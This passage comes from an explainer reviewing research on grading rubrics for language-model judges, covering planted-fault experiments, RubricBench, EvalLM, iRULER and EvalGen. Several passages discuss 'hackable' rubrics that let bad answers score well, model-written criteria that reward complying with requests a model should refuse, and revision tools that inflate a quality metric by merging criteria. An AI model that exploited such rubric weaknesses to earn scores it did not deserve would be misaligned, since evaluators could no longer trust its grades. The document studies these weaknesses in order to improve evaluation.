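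To check the weights, Aich and colleagues rank the criteria by points and by content validity ratio, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If the joke earned 5 points, the technical terms 3 and the sunlight 1, the correlation would be −1, because the panel considers the sunlight most essential and the joke least. If the points were reversed, it would be 1.

For each rubric, they also calculate the largest share of the total score that an answer can keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel called essential. The average over 60 expert-written rubrics was 95%. A sensible rubric of 20 equally important criteria would have the same figure, so it is only useful for comparing rubrics of similar length.

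### An experiment with planted faults

To test whether the signals can identify a fault, Aich and colleagues planted faults in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Thirty came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as reports, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers introduced one fault at a time, mostly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite, merge or duplicate criteria.

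They damaged half the criteria in each of the 60 rubrics, once for each of the eight faults other than miscalibrated weights, which gave 480 variants. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made variants with a quarter of the criteria damaged and variants with three quarters damaged. This added 240, for a total of 720. GPT-5.5 scored the originals and the variants on 17 signals.

Hackable criteria had the largest effect on the average content validity ratio, with a Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of −2.83. Cohen's d was −2.04 for rigid criteria and −1.85 for misaligned ones. A panel of three models from Anthropic and Google gave similar figures, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. The ratio also fell further when more of the criteria had one of these faults, so it is a rough guide to how much of the set is faulty. The redundancy score rose only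 for redundant criteria, but it was no higher with three quarters of the criteria duplicated than with a quarter. This is expected, because the score averages over the similar pairs and ignores how many there are.

Other faults mainly changed the length of the rubric. Deleting half the criteria removed 7.3 criteria on average, duplicating half added 7.3, and merging criteria in pairs removed 3.9. Subjective language and ungrounded verification barely changed any signal.

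Aich and colleagues then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the fault from the changes in the 17 signals, and tested it on tasks not used in training. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 variants with half their criteria damaged, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. In most of its errors, it confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Counting each of those pairs as a single fault raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Adding miscalibrated weights as a ninth possible fault, with the pairs kept separate, lowered its accuracy from 75.0% to 72.0%.

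Claude Opus 4.8 did worse when shown each rubric and asked to name the fault or answer "none". It was right in 56.7% of cases, including the undamaged originals. It answered "misaligned" far too often, never identified ungrounded verification, and judged only 18% of the originals to be sound, though some of them may have had real faults.

The comparison is unfair to Claude because the classifier used the difference between each variant and its original, whereas Claude was given one rubric at a time. The difference is a strong clue, since a rubric that has just lost seven criteria is almost certainly missing something. Someone checking a new rubric has no original, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that this person would need norms from many comparable rubrics instead. Ordinary rubrics can also have several faults at once, which might make the pattern less clear. The classifier would therefore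 probably score below 75.0% on a new rubric.

### Weights that run against importance

Signals that depend on the wording of criteria can't detect bad weights. Aich and colleagues confirmed this by moving points from essential to inessential criteria in 35 rubrics without changing the wording. Of the 17 signals, 16 didn't respond, and the exception was the only one that uses the weights in its formula. The correlation between weight and necessity, which they calculate separately, fell from 0.19 to −0.52 when they moved about a quarter of the points.

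The same correlation was often low in the experts' own rubrics. It could be calculated for 48 of the 60, because in each of the other 12 the panel rated all the criteria equally necessary. It averaged 0.195 and was negative in 10 of the 48, meaning that those 10 rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

A fifth of the expert rubrics may have their weights backwards, but the evidence is not strong enough to conclude this. Experts chose the weights, while the panel that disagreed with them was a language model. A negative correlation can also be slight, and a panel of five can give only six different ratios, so many criteria tie. Someone who knows the task should recheck the ten rubrics.

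### Why merging criteria can raise a quality score

Weighted relevance, a signal of rubric quality, moved in the wrong direction when Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria into compound ones. It rose (d = 1.50), and it rose further as they merged more of the criteria. By this measure the rubrics had improved, although the judge could no longer give credit for meeting half of a compound requirement.

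The formula explains why. Simulated experts list the objectives of the task and give each objective $j$ a weight $W_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. They then rate how relevant each criterion $i$ is to each objective, which gives a value $R_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Weighted relevance is the average over all $M$ criteria:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} W_j R_{ij}$$

Suppose the photosynthesis task has two objectives, explaining the role of sunlight and explaining the role of water, each with a weight of 0.5. The criterion "Mentions sunlight" is fully relevant to the first objective and irrelevant to the second, so it contributes 0.5. "Mentions water" also contributes 0.5, so the average is 0.5. If the two are merged into "Mentions sunlight and water", the new criterion is fully relevant to both objectives and contributes 1. The merge doubles the score, even though the rubric covers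 the same content.

Merging real duplicates doesn't have this effect. If the rubric also contained "Refers to sunlight", merging it with "Mentions sunlight" would produce another criterion worth 0.5, and the average would stay the same. So the score improves when a merge damages the rubric, but not when a merge removes a duplicate.

A tool that revises a rubric automatically and keeps the changes that raise average relevance will therefore tend towards a few sprawling criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria next to the average. Adding up relevance instead of averaging it would remove the incentive to merge criteria, but a tool could then raise the total by adding duplicates.

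### Finding faults with sample answers

Another way to check a rubric is to apply it to actual answers, which requires neither a clean original nor a panel. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) do this as part of a system that writes and revises criteria. They collect five answers to the task from a strong model and three from a weaker one, then compare how often the two groups pass each criterion.

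If the stronger model's answers pass a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker model's 30%, the difference is 0.5, and the criterion helps to separate good answers from bad. A criterion that every answer passes has a difference of 0 and doesn't help. The system deletes criteria with a difference below −0.10, because they seem to reward worse answers. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in the respect that the criterion measures. If the stronger model's answers are wordier, the test could delete a good criterion about brevity.

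To find missing criteria, one system has a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists what the answer lacks. The system also generates deliberately bad answers, has a reviewer list their defects, and adds criteria for any relevant defect that the rubric doesn't cover. This directly tests whether the rubric is hackable, meaning that a bad answer could score well on it.

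On four benchmarks with expert-written criteria, Rubricon's rubrics ranked models' answers in an order closer to the one the experts' rubrics gave. Across those four and a fifth benchmark based on human preferences, Tkachenko and colleagues report a 9% improvement over the best competing method. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well any one of these checks works.

### Criteria by people and by models

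Language models now write many of the criteria that other models apply, and Shen and colleagues found that carelessly generated criteria can lower a judge's accuracy. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written criteria with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs of answers, where the judge had to choose the answer that people preferred.

The answer pairs were difficult ones chosen from existing datasets. Some had complicated instructions, some had a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident, and some had led judge models into faulty reasoning. For each instruction, two people independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the final sets had four to six criteria.

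Each judge then chose between the answers with no criteria, with criteria that it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
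| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Writing their own criteria helped all seven of these judges, but human criteria helped each of them by 22 to 28 percentage points more.

The criteria seem to cause most of this gap. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with human criteria and 61% with Gemini's criteria. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Having the models write more criteria or revise their existing ones didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many sets it sampled, but it reached 75.4% with just two human criteria chosen at random.

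Many of the model-written criteria had faults that appear in RIFT. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because their matching rule was strict and a sensible extra criterion would also count. In a separate, more informative comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 17.9% of model-written criteria as irrelevant to what the user wanted, against 10.1% of human ones, and 12.8% as extremely rigid, against 7.7%.

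The worst failures came when the model took the request at face value. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a 3% rate passed and one that asked for the rate failed. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human criteria required the answer to say so, but the model's required a complete converter that used a specified software library.

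The gap between the model's own criteria and human ones was largest for requests that a model should refuse. With one method of generating criteria, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own criteria and 91.3% using human ones. Its own criteria tended to reward responses that did what the user had asked.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that are hard for models, and their human criteria went through two writers, a reviewer and several checks, which is more care than most evaluators take. The models in the table are also no longer the newest.

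Newer models still write criteria that differ a lot from experts'. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B write criteria for 105 medical questions from HealthBench. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers to pass or fail every criterion in one set, and checked how this affected their scores on the other set.

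Making an answer fail all the model-written criteria also made it fail 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria that it had previously passed. But making an answer pass all of Opus 5's criteria made it pass only 11% of the physicians' criteria that it had previously failed, and the other two models' criteria produced no clear gain. A developer could use criteria like these to detect that a chatbot has got worse, but using them as a target for improvement would achieve little that physicians had asked for. Part of the difference may be trivial, since an answer bad enough to fail every criterion in one set is likely to be bad by any standard.

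Criteria written by experts can overlap too. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to change the verdict on one criterion, then checked whether other verdicts in the same set changed. The physicians' sets had the most overlap of the four. When an edit made one of their criteria fail, at least one other also failed in 53% of cases. This figure probably overstates redundancy in RIFT's sense, because deleting one sentence can make an answer fail two quite different requirements. Even so, experts' criteria are worth checking for overlap.

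### Criteria that don't carry over between models

Even if a model writes reasonable criteria, another model may apply them differently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with GER-Eval, in which one model writes a rubric and several models score the same texts with it. The test used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Some of the rubrics were repetitive from the start. Given only a description of the task, the models wrote five or six criteria per rubric on average. About 92% of GPT-4o's criteria were distinct from the others in the same rubric, but only 63% of Llama's were.

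Siro and colleagues then measured agreement between the models with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all judges give each text the same score and around 0 if their scores are unrelated. For replies in casual conversation, agreement was good on Llama's criteria, between 0.73 and 0.81. It varied more on GPT-4o's, from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For summaries of biomedical research, it was between −0.02 and 0.19 on every criterion, including "Accuracy" and "Relevance", whichever model had written the criterion.

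Siro and colleagues suggest that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". The conversation results don't fit this very well, since criteria carried over between models there. The biomedical results may also have more to do with the judges than with the criteria. When the same models scored the biomedical summaries with human-written criteria, their correlations with human scores were only −0.09 to 0.30. Models that can't judge a biomedical summary reliably will disagree about it under almost any rubric, so testing whether criteria carry over requires judges that are competent at the task.

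## Reviewing a criteria set by refining, merging and splitting

An author can often repair a faulty criteria set by refining a criterion (rewording it), merging criteria that measure the same quality, or splitting a criterion that covers several qualities. In *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a language model suggested these repairs to people writing criteria. None of the three adds a missing criterion or corrects bad weights, so they address only some of the faults listed in RIFT.

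EvalLM is a program that lets developers of language model applications compare two prompts (the instructions they give the model). It runs both prompts on the same inputs, and a judge model compares the outputs on the developer's own criteria. One task in the research was to explain science to young children, so some of the criteria resemble those in the photosynthesis rubric.

Before building their tool, Kim and colleagues interviewed eight people who designed prompts for new applications. All eight checked outputs by hand, usually one to three at a time, because no standard measure covered the qualities they cared about. Several added criteria when they noticed unexpected flaws, and some found it hard to define success on a criterion.

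A criterion in EvalLM has only a name and a description. For each criterion, the judge explains how the two outputs compare, quotes a few words from each as evidence, and scores each out of 10. Criteria don't include descriptions of the score levels because Kim and colleagues thought writing them would be too much work for users, and in early trials, descriptions written by a model could make the evaluations worse.

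### A method from questionnaire design

Psychologists have a similar problem when they study something they can't measure directly, such as anxiety. They write a set of questions, called a scale, whose answers together indicate how anxious a person is. To develop a scale, they collect candidate questions from earlier research or from new data, ask outside reviewers to check them, have test respondents explain how they understood each question, and remove questions that add little.

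Kim and colleagues based much of EvalLM on the process of developing questionnaires. Users can take criteria from a built-in dictionary of published ones, or write new ones after reading outputs. Like interviews with test respondents, the judge's explanations can reveal that a criterion has been misunderstood. A separate review tool replaces the outside reviewers. Merging comes from item reduction, the stage at which questionnaire developers remove redundant questions, while splitting comes from research suggesting that people evaluate text more accurately with fine-grained criteria.

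The comparison with questionnaires is limited because EvalLM's review tool has only the wording of the criteria to work from. Questionnaire developers usually decide which questions to cut by using people's answers, for instance by checking how strongly the answers to different questions correlate.

An amount of overlap that is healthy in a questionnaire could be a fault in a rubric. Ten questions about anxiety should correlate because they all measure anxiety, and averaging them reduces the effect of any badly worded one. The criteria in a rubric are more like separate scales, so if two of them measure the same quality, that quality counts twice.

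### What the three prompts ask for

The review tool consists of three prompts to GPT-4, one each for refining, merging and splitting. Kim and colleagues kept them separate because a criterion may need more than one kind of repair and users may want to choose between the repairs. Each prompt contains the task instruction and the full list of criteria, but no outputs or scores. GPT-4 has to explain the faults before it writes the revised criteria. The tool runs when the user asks for it or hasn't changed the criteria for a while.

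| Operation | What counts as a fault | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | The criterion is too general for the task, or its description is unclear. | Rephrase the name and description to make them clearer and more specific to the task. |
| Merge | Two or more criteria partly measure the same feature of the output. | Combine only the overlapping parts into a new criterion, without making it too broad. |
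| Split | The criterion is too broad and covers several distinct qualities. | Divide it into specific criteria that don't overlap. |

All three prompts let the model return an empty list if nothing needs changing. Kim and colleagues included this option because language models tend to follow instructions too readily, so a model told to look for faults may report some even in a good set.

They also say that, as a second safeguard, the revised criteria should neither add nor remove information. But the refining prompt forbids the model only to remove details and explicitly allows it to add them, and the merging and splitting prompts contain no rule about either. A split can therefore introduce a requirement that the criterion's author never had in mind.

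The refining prompt also doesn't distinguish general criteria from vague ones. It counts "The text has no grammatical errors" as vague because the criterion applies to almost any text, even though its meaning is clear. Adapting such a criterion to the task may help the judge, but it makes the scores harder to compare with those from other evaluations. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem with task-specific criteria and suggest organising them under more general ones.

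The merging prompt has a more serious gap, because it keeps only what the two criteria share. Suppose an author describes Clarity as covering the order of ideas and word choice, and Simplicity as covering word choice and sentence length. A model that follows the prompt exactly will write a new criterion about word choice alone.

When users accept a suggestion in EvalLM, the program adds it to the set, and they can then delete the old criteria. If they delete Clarity and Simplicity, the rubric no longer covers the order of ideas or sentence length. If they keep both, word choice counts three times. The best fix would be to keep the new criterion and remove word choice from the other two, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do this.

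### Three revisions that users accepted

Kim and colleagues give one example of each operation from their user study, in which people wrote criteria for two tasks: explaining a scientific fact to a young child and suggesting new angles on a news story. The descriptions here are paraphrased.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | Explainability: the response explains an angle in detail. | Clarity of Explanation: the response explains every angle clearly and in detail, so that the user understands why and how it offers a different view of the story. |
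| Merge | Child-Friendly Language: the response is readable for a young child, with suitable sentences and vocabulary. | Child-Friendly Communication: the vocabulary and sentence structure suit a young child's comprehension. |
| | Child-Friendly Understandability: a young child can understand the response, and its sentences and vocabulary are suitable. | |
| Split | Engagingness: the response is engaging, so that a young child can understand the concept. | Simplicity: the language and concepts are simple enough for a young child. |
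| | | Creativity: the response has creative elements, such as analogies or stories, that make the concept interesting. |

The original wording didn't make clear whether a response that suggests five angles and explains only one should pass. Under the refined wording, it fails. However, the refinement made the criterion worse in one respect, by also requiring the explanation to be clear. A judge now has to combine clarity and detail in one score, so a long, muddled explanation could get almost any mark.

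The merge is easier to defend because the two original descriptions contained nearly the same sentence about vocabulary and sentence structure. But Understandability also covered whether a child could understand the response as a whole, while the merged criterion covers only words and sentences. An explanation in simple words with its steps in the wrong order would have lost marks under Understandability but could get full marks under the merged criterion.

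The split is the hardest to assess because the original criterion was confused. Its name refers to engagement, but its description connects engagement with understanding. Simplicity now covers understanding, and Creativity covers engagement. The participant said the suggestion helped them see how the two differed and were related.

Even so, the split changed the meaning of "engaging". Creativity covers only one way of interesting a child, and its focus on analogies and stories is new. A lively explanation that asks the child to guess where a tree gets its food might score badly on Creativity because it contains neither. The participant may have wanted analogies and stories all along, in which case the new criteria are an improvement, but they still change the rubric rather than just clarify it.

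Creativity may also be difficult for the judge to score. Kim and colleagues examined GPT-4's explanations of its scores and found that it struggled to assess creativity and sometimes interpreted criteria superficially. For example, it accepted that some news headlines addressed ethical dilemmas just because they contained the phrase "ethical concerns".

### Whether revision improved the judge's verdicts

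Kim and colleagues tested the revised criteria on 19 requests from MT-Bench. This set has 80 requests, with pairs of language model answers and votes by one to three people on which answer was better. They chose writing and role-play requests, such as one for a travel blog about Hawaii, because these are the most subjective.

GPT-4 compared the answers in three ways. In the first, it chose the answer it judged better overall. In the second, it used three general criteria that a model had selected from a list of 12 as the most relevant to the request. In the third, it used the same three criteria after the review tool had split and refined them, with every suggestion accepted. In the second and third, the answer that won on more criteria won the comparison. The researchers gave GPT-4 each pair in both orders and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of position.

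| Method | Agreement with people | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.699 | 0.430 |
| General criteria | 0.639 | 0.420 |
| Refined and split criteria | 0.713 | 0.485 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, measures agreement beyond chance. It was 0.496 between two randomly chosen human annotators, so GPT-4 with the revised criteria agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

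The lead over a simple judgement of overall quality is only 1.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of one request if spread evenly over 19 requests. The lead over the general criteria is 7.4 points, or about one and a half requests. MT-Bench has several pairs of answers for each request, but the extra pairs add less evidence than the same number of new requests would, because all the pairs for one request share the same criteria, and good criteria improve the judge's results on all of them. Kim and colleagues call the findings preliminary and report no margin of error.

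Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. The third condition had more criteria than the second, averaging about five per pair in a sample the researchers examined. A majority vote over five criteria may be more reliable than a vote over three, however the criteria are worded. The test also doesn't separate the effects of splitting and refining, and it leaves out merging.

The travel blog example suggests how revision might help. When GPT-4 judged overall quality, it considered only how many attractions an answer covered. With the revised criteria, it also considered how well the answer described them. The revised criteria did worse where one requirement mattered much more than the others, because all criteria had an equal vote. Readability, for example, counted as much as not giving a wrong medical diagnosis.

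Agreement was lower with the general criteria than with no criteria, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that carelessly generated criteria can lower a judge's accuracy. Dividing criteria more finely isn't always the best remedy. When RAND tested five methods of automatic grading, including one that decomposed the criteria, a single rubric brought the largest improvement over the baseline.

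In a second check, two people with experience of marking written assignments read GPT-4's explanations for 194 scores on the revised criteria. An error counted if either of them found it. Nearly all the explanations were faithful to the outputs (99.1%) and consistent with the scores (98.6%), but only 84.2% discussed only the criterion being scored. In the others, GPT-4 often compared how detailed the two answers were, although the criterion was not about detail. GPT-4 had been instructed in the judging prompt to write about only one criterion at a time.

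Even after splitting and refining, about one in six explanations referred to a quality outside the criterion being scored. Other qualities could have influenced the scores more than this suggests, because a judge can be influenced by something it leaves out of its explanation. The researchers didn't check explanations for the general criteria in the same way, so this result doesn't show whether the revisions helped GPT-4 keep the criteria apart.

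### What users did with the suggestions

For the user study, Kim and colleagues recruited 12 people who had experience writing prompts. Each participant did two tasks of 35 minutes, one with the full version of EvalLM and the other with a version that had neither the judge nor the review tool. The researchers varied the order and asked everyone to finish with criteria that were comprehensive, mutually exclusive and clear. Participants then rated their own criteria on these three qualities from 1 to 7.

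| Measure | Full version | Without judge and review tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the final set | 4.25 | 4.00 | 0.55 |
| Changes to the criteria | 22.67 | 13.33 | 0.04 |
| Rated clarity | 6.42 | 4.92 | below 0.01 |
| Rated comprehensiveness | 6.00 | 4.75 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By this standard, participants changed their criteria more with the full version and found them clearer. The difference in comprehensiveness just misses the threshold, and with only 12 people it could still be real. The third rating, mutual exclusivity, did not improve significantly, so there is no good evidence that the tool reduced overlap between criteria, which is what merging is for.

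It is also hard to say how much the review tool contributed to the improvement in clarity. The other version lacked both the review tool and the judge, and reading a judge's explanations can also show someone that a criterion is unclear. Participants knew which version they were using and had just watched it improve their wording, which may have made their ratings more generous. Only the participants rated their criteria as clearer, so the study doesn't show whether another reader or a judge would agree.

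The records of what participants did are more informative. On average, participants accepted at least one suggestion from 31.3% of the reviews, and 78.6% of their final criteria had gone through a suggested revision. In both versions, they took most of their criteria from the dictionary. They edited 75.8% of these with the full version and 17.4% with the other. The tool seems to have been good at getting people to adapt a standard criterion instead of using it unchanged.

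Users also ignored all the suggestions in more than two thirds of the reviews, but in the MT-Bench test the program accepted every suggestion. That test may therefore underestimate how well the tool works when a person rejects the bad suggestions.

### Overlap that the definitions don't show

The review tool's main limitation is that it doesn't use scores. For example, Step-by-step clarity and Simplicity have separate definitions, so the merging prompt should keep them separate. But a judge might give nine out of ten explanations the same score on both.

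Scores for word choice and for the order of ideas may rise and fall together for two likely reasons. Writers who choose easy words may also order their ideas carefully, so that the two qualities really do occur together. Or the judge's impression of one quality may affect its score for the other, which is known as the halo effect. In the second case, merging the criteria would hide the problem without improving the judge. Statistical tests on the scores can help detect such overlap, which a review of the definitions can't reveal.

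The tool can also make the opposite mistake. A model might suggest merging "the summary is accurate" and "the summary agrees with the article" because they sound alike. But a summary that repeats a mistake from its article agrees with the article and is still inaccurate. If the articles contain many mistakes, the two criteria will often get different scores, and merging them would lose useful information.

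EvalLM already collects some of the necessary data. It records every evaluation, and a separate screen shows how often the judge agrees with itself and with a second model. Kim and colleagues describe an imaginary developer, Emily, who accepts a suggestion to split "Familiarity" into "Language Simplicity" and "Relatability". She then runs 40 samples and notices that the two judges often disagree about Language Simplicity. When she reads those cases, she finds that GPT-4 also assesses sentence complexity. She wanted to assess only the words, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary".

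In this story, the review tool itself suggested the ambiguous criterion, and Emily discovered the problem by comparing scores. But the screen shows agreement on only one criterion at a time. To find overlap, she would have to compare the scores on Language Simplicity with those on Relatability. EvalLM could in principle give these comparisons to the model that reviews the criteria.

### How merging and splitting undo each other

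Merging and splitting can also repeatedly undo each other. If a model merges Clarity and Simplicity into "Easy to follow", it may then respond to the splitting prompt by dividing the new criterion into two much like the originals, because the order of the ideas and the choice of words are distinct qualities. In the next review, the model could decide that those two overlap and merge them again.

This can happen because the two prompts use different tests. Merging requires only some overlap between two criteria, while splitting requires only that one criterion covers distinct qualities. Many pairs of related qualities overlap enough to be merged when they are separate criteria, but are still distinct enough to be split once they are combined. The prompts also contain only the current criteria, not the changes the user has already accepted, so the model can suggest reversing one of them. In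 EvalLM the user can refuse the suggestion, but a fully automatic version would need a record of earlier changes or a rule for when to stop.

A single round of merging and then splitting can be useful. Suppose again that Clarity covers order and word choice, and Simplicity covers word choice and sentence length. Merging the two and then splitting the result could produce separate criteria for order, word choice and sentence length. This would remove the overlap without losing anything, which neither merging nor splitting would do alone.

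Merging or splitting criteria can also change how much each quality counts. If the four criteria in the original photosynthesis rubric have equal weights, Clarity and Simplicity together make up half the total, and "Engaging and complete" makes up a quarter. Merging Clarity with Simplicity and splitting "Engaging and complete" still leaves four criteria. If these are also weighted equally, ease of reading drops to a quarter of the total, while engagement and completeness together rise to half. Someone who only wanted to tidy the rubric may not notice this shift.

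One way to decide whether to merge two criteria is to ask whether a developer would respond differently to a low score on each. For example, explanations with steps in the wrong order and explanations that use hard words would need different changes to the prompt. That is a reason to keep the two criteria separate. If together they count for too much, the author can reduce their weights instead of merging them.

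### MetricMate and iRULER

Later tools let users work with example outputs as well as definitions. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which users sort outputs into groups, such as those they like and those they don't, and a model suggests criteria that distinguish the groups. Users can then divide each criterion into smaller statements that an output passes or fails. The program shows passing and failing outputs for each statement. Users who disagree can reword the statement or correct the verdict, and the judge receives the corrected verdicts as examples.

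Unlike a split in EvalLM, this keeps the broad criterion in place above the smaller statements, so a user can check whether the statements still cover what the criterion meant. The statements aren't necessarily clearer, though. One example divides "friendliness" into "the use of greetings" and "friendly tone", and the second is as vague as the original.

The method for suggesting statements also has a weakness. The program represents the criterion and the outputs as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, sorts the outputs by their distance from the criterion, and starts a new group at each large gap. A model then writes a statement for each group. But two outputs can be equally far from "friendliness" for different reasons, perhaps because one is rude and the other is about something else, so the groups don't necessarily correspond to different aspects of the criterion.

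Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed MetricMate after a study in which six people wrote criteria for a hospital chatbot that questions patients before an appointment. Participants could easily pick out bad responses but struggled to explain what was wrong with them, which is a good reason to start from examples. They also disagreed about what was good. One wanted the chatbot to leave out remarks such as saying it was sorry the patient was unwell, while two others welcomed them as a sign of empathy. Refining the criteria would not settle this disagreement, because the participants wanted different things. The researchers left a formal user study for later, so they offer no evidence that MetricMate leads to better criteria.

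*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thoroughly tested tool, which reviews a complete rubric, including the level descriptions, against a "rubric-of-rubrics" with three criteria: how well the rubric's criteria fit the task, how distinct its levels are, and how descriptive its language is. Users can ask why their rubric got its score and why it didn't score higher. They can also ask for an example of a better rubric and adopt it with one click.

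In the main experiment, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for students' speeches. One group used iRULER. A second saw the scores from the rubric-of-rubrics without explanations, and a third saw an overall score and a general comment. The second and third groups could ask a chatbot for help. On a scale of 0 to 100, the finished rubrics scored 86.3 with iRULER, 79.7 with unexplained scores and 78.4 with general comments. iRULER's lead over both was statistically significant at a strict threshold of 0.002, which Bai and colleagues used because they made many comparisons.

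A language model produced these scores using the same rubric-of-rubrics that had guided the iRULER group. The group may therefore have learned to satisfy the scorer, and the model itself may have written some of the text it scored. The group had a similar lead on a separate score that didn't use the rubric-of-rubrics (83.1, compared with 77.4 and 76.8), but a language model produced that score too. Bai and colleagues had two English tutors check the model's scoring, and its total scores agreed closely with theirs. However, the tutors marked essays from another experiment, so this agreement is little evidence that the model can recognise a good rubric.

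The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three individual criteria, the time they took or the number of revisions they made. Participants found iRULER more helpful than unexplained scores (2.3 against 1.1 on a scale from −3 to 3), but not significantly more helpful than general comments (1.7).

Bai and colleagues also had 48 people revise essays, but this experiment is less relevant here because the criteria were fixed. Scored against those criteria, essays improved by 30.8 points with iRULER and by 23.8 points with the same rubric without explanations, a difference that wasn't significant.

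None of the three criteria in the rubric-of-rubrics is specifically about redundancy, though the explanations could still draw attention to it. One participant said they hadn't noticed an overlap until they read about it in the feedback.

Applying a rubric can reveal overlap between its criteria. In a small study without a comparison group, six people wrote rubrics, applied them to a piece of writing and then revised them, about twice on average. One participant noticed that the edits suggested for a criterion called "Organization" also corrected grammar, and decided to limit the criterion to structure. Someone reviewing only the definition could easily have missed this, because the problem was in how the model applied it. Another participant found it overwhelming to think about the quality of the rubric and the quality of the writing at the same time.

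## Revising criteria after reading outputs

People often change their criteria after reading some outputs. Suppose an explanation of photosynthesis includes advice that the child look at the sun to see where plants get their energy. This is dangerous, but it wouldn't clearly lose marks under any of the four criteria in the example rubric, and few authors would think to forbid it in advance. Reading outputs also reveals unclear wording. The rubric requires the explanation to cover water, but its author may not have considered whether "plants love rain" is enough until they read an explanation with nothing else about water.

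Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

In EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the prompt that a developer wants to test and suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Developers can also write their own criteria, or grade at least five outputs before choosing any. For each criterion, they decide whether to check it with a short computer program, which is better for enforcing a word limit, for example, or with a language model, which is better for judging tone.

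GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check. While it works, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen uses these grades to choose between the versions. The best version fails a large share of the bad outputs (its coverage, $c$) and a small share of the good ones (its false failure rate, $f$). EvalGen combines the two in one score:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

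A check that fails every output has perfect coverage but an alignment of 0, because it also fails all the good outputs. At the end, the developer sees how well each check matches the grades and can apply all the checks to the remaining outputs.

A "bad" grade in EvalGen applies to the whole output, so it doesn't show which fault the developer had in mind. Four of the nine people who later tried the program asked to grade each criterion separately.

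Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier program that chooses criteria without human input. On descriptions of Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On notes from doctor-patient calls, both programs' checks caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. Human input led to fewer checks on both tasks and better results on one. But the researchers supplied that input themselves, and neither program produced checks that a developer could safely use without supervision.

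Nine people who built language model applications at work took part in the user study. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe them without hashtags.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they noticed new types of mistakes, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required the entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

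Another criterion, the ban on hashtags, meant different things to different participants. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the output to leave out Nike, while another wanted it to include Nike without the hash symbol. Both got the same check, a search for the symbol, which matched only the second participant's intent. The first participant worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs.

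The two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found it useful, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more. The grades could also be unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

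Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They conclude that people can't completely settle the criteria before judging some outputs. A new model or prompt can also produce new faults, so people may need to revise the criteria again.

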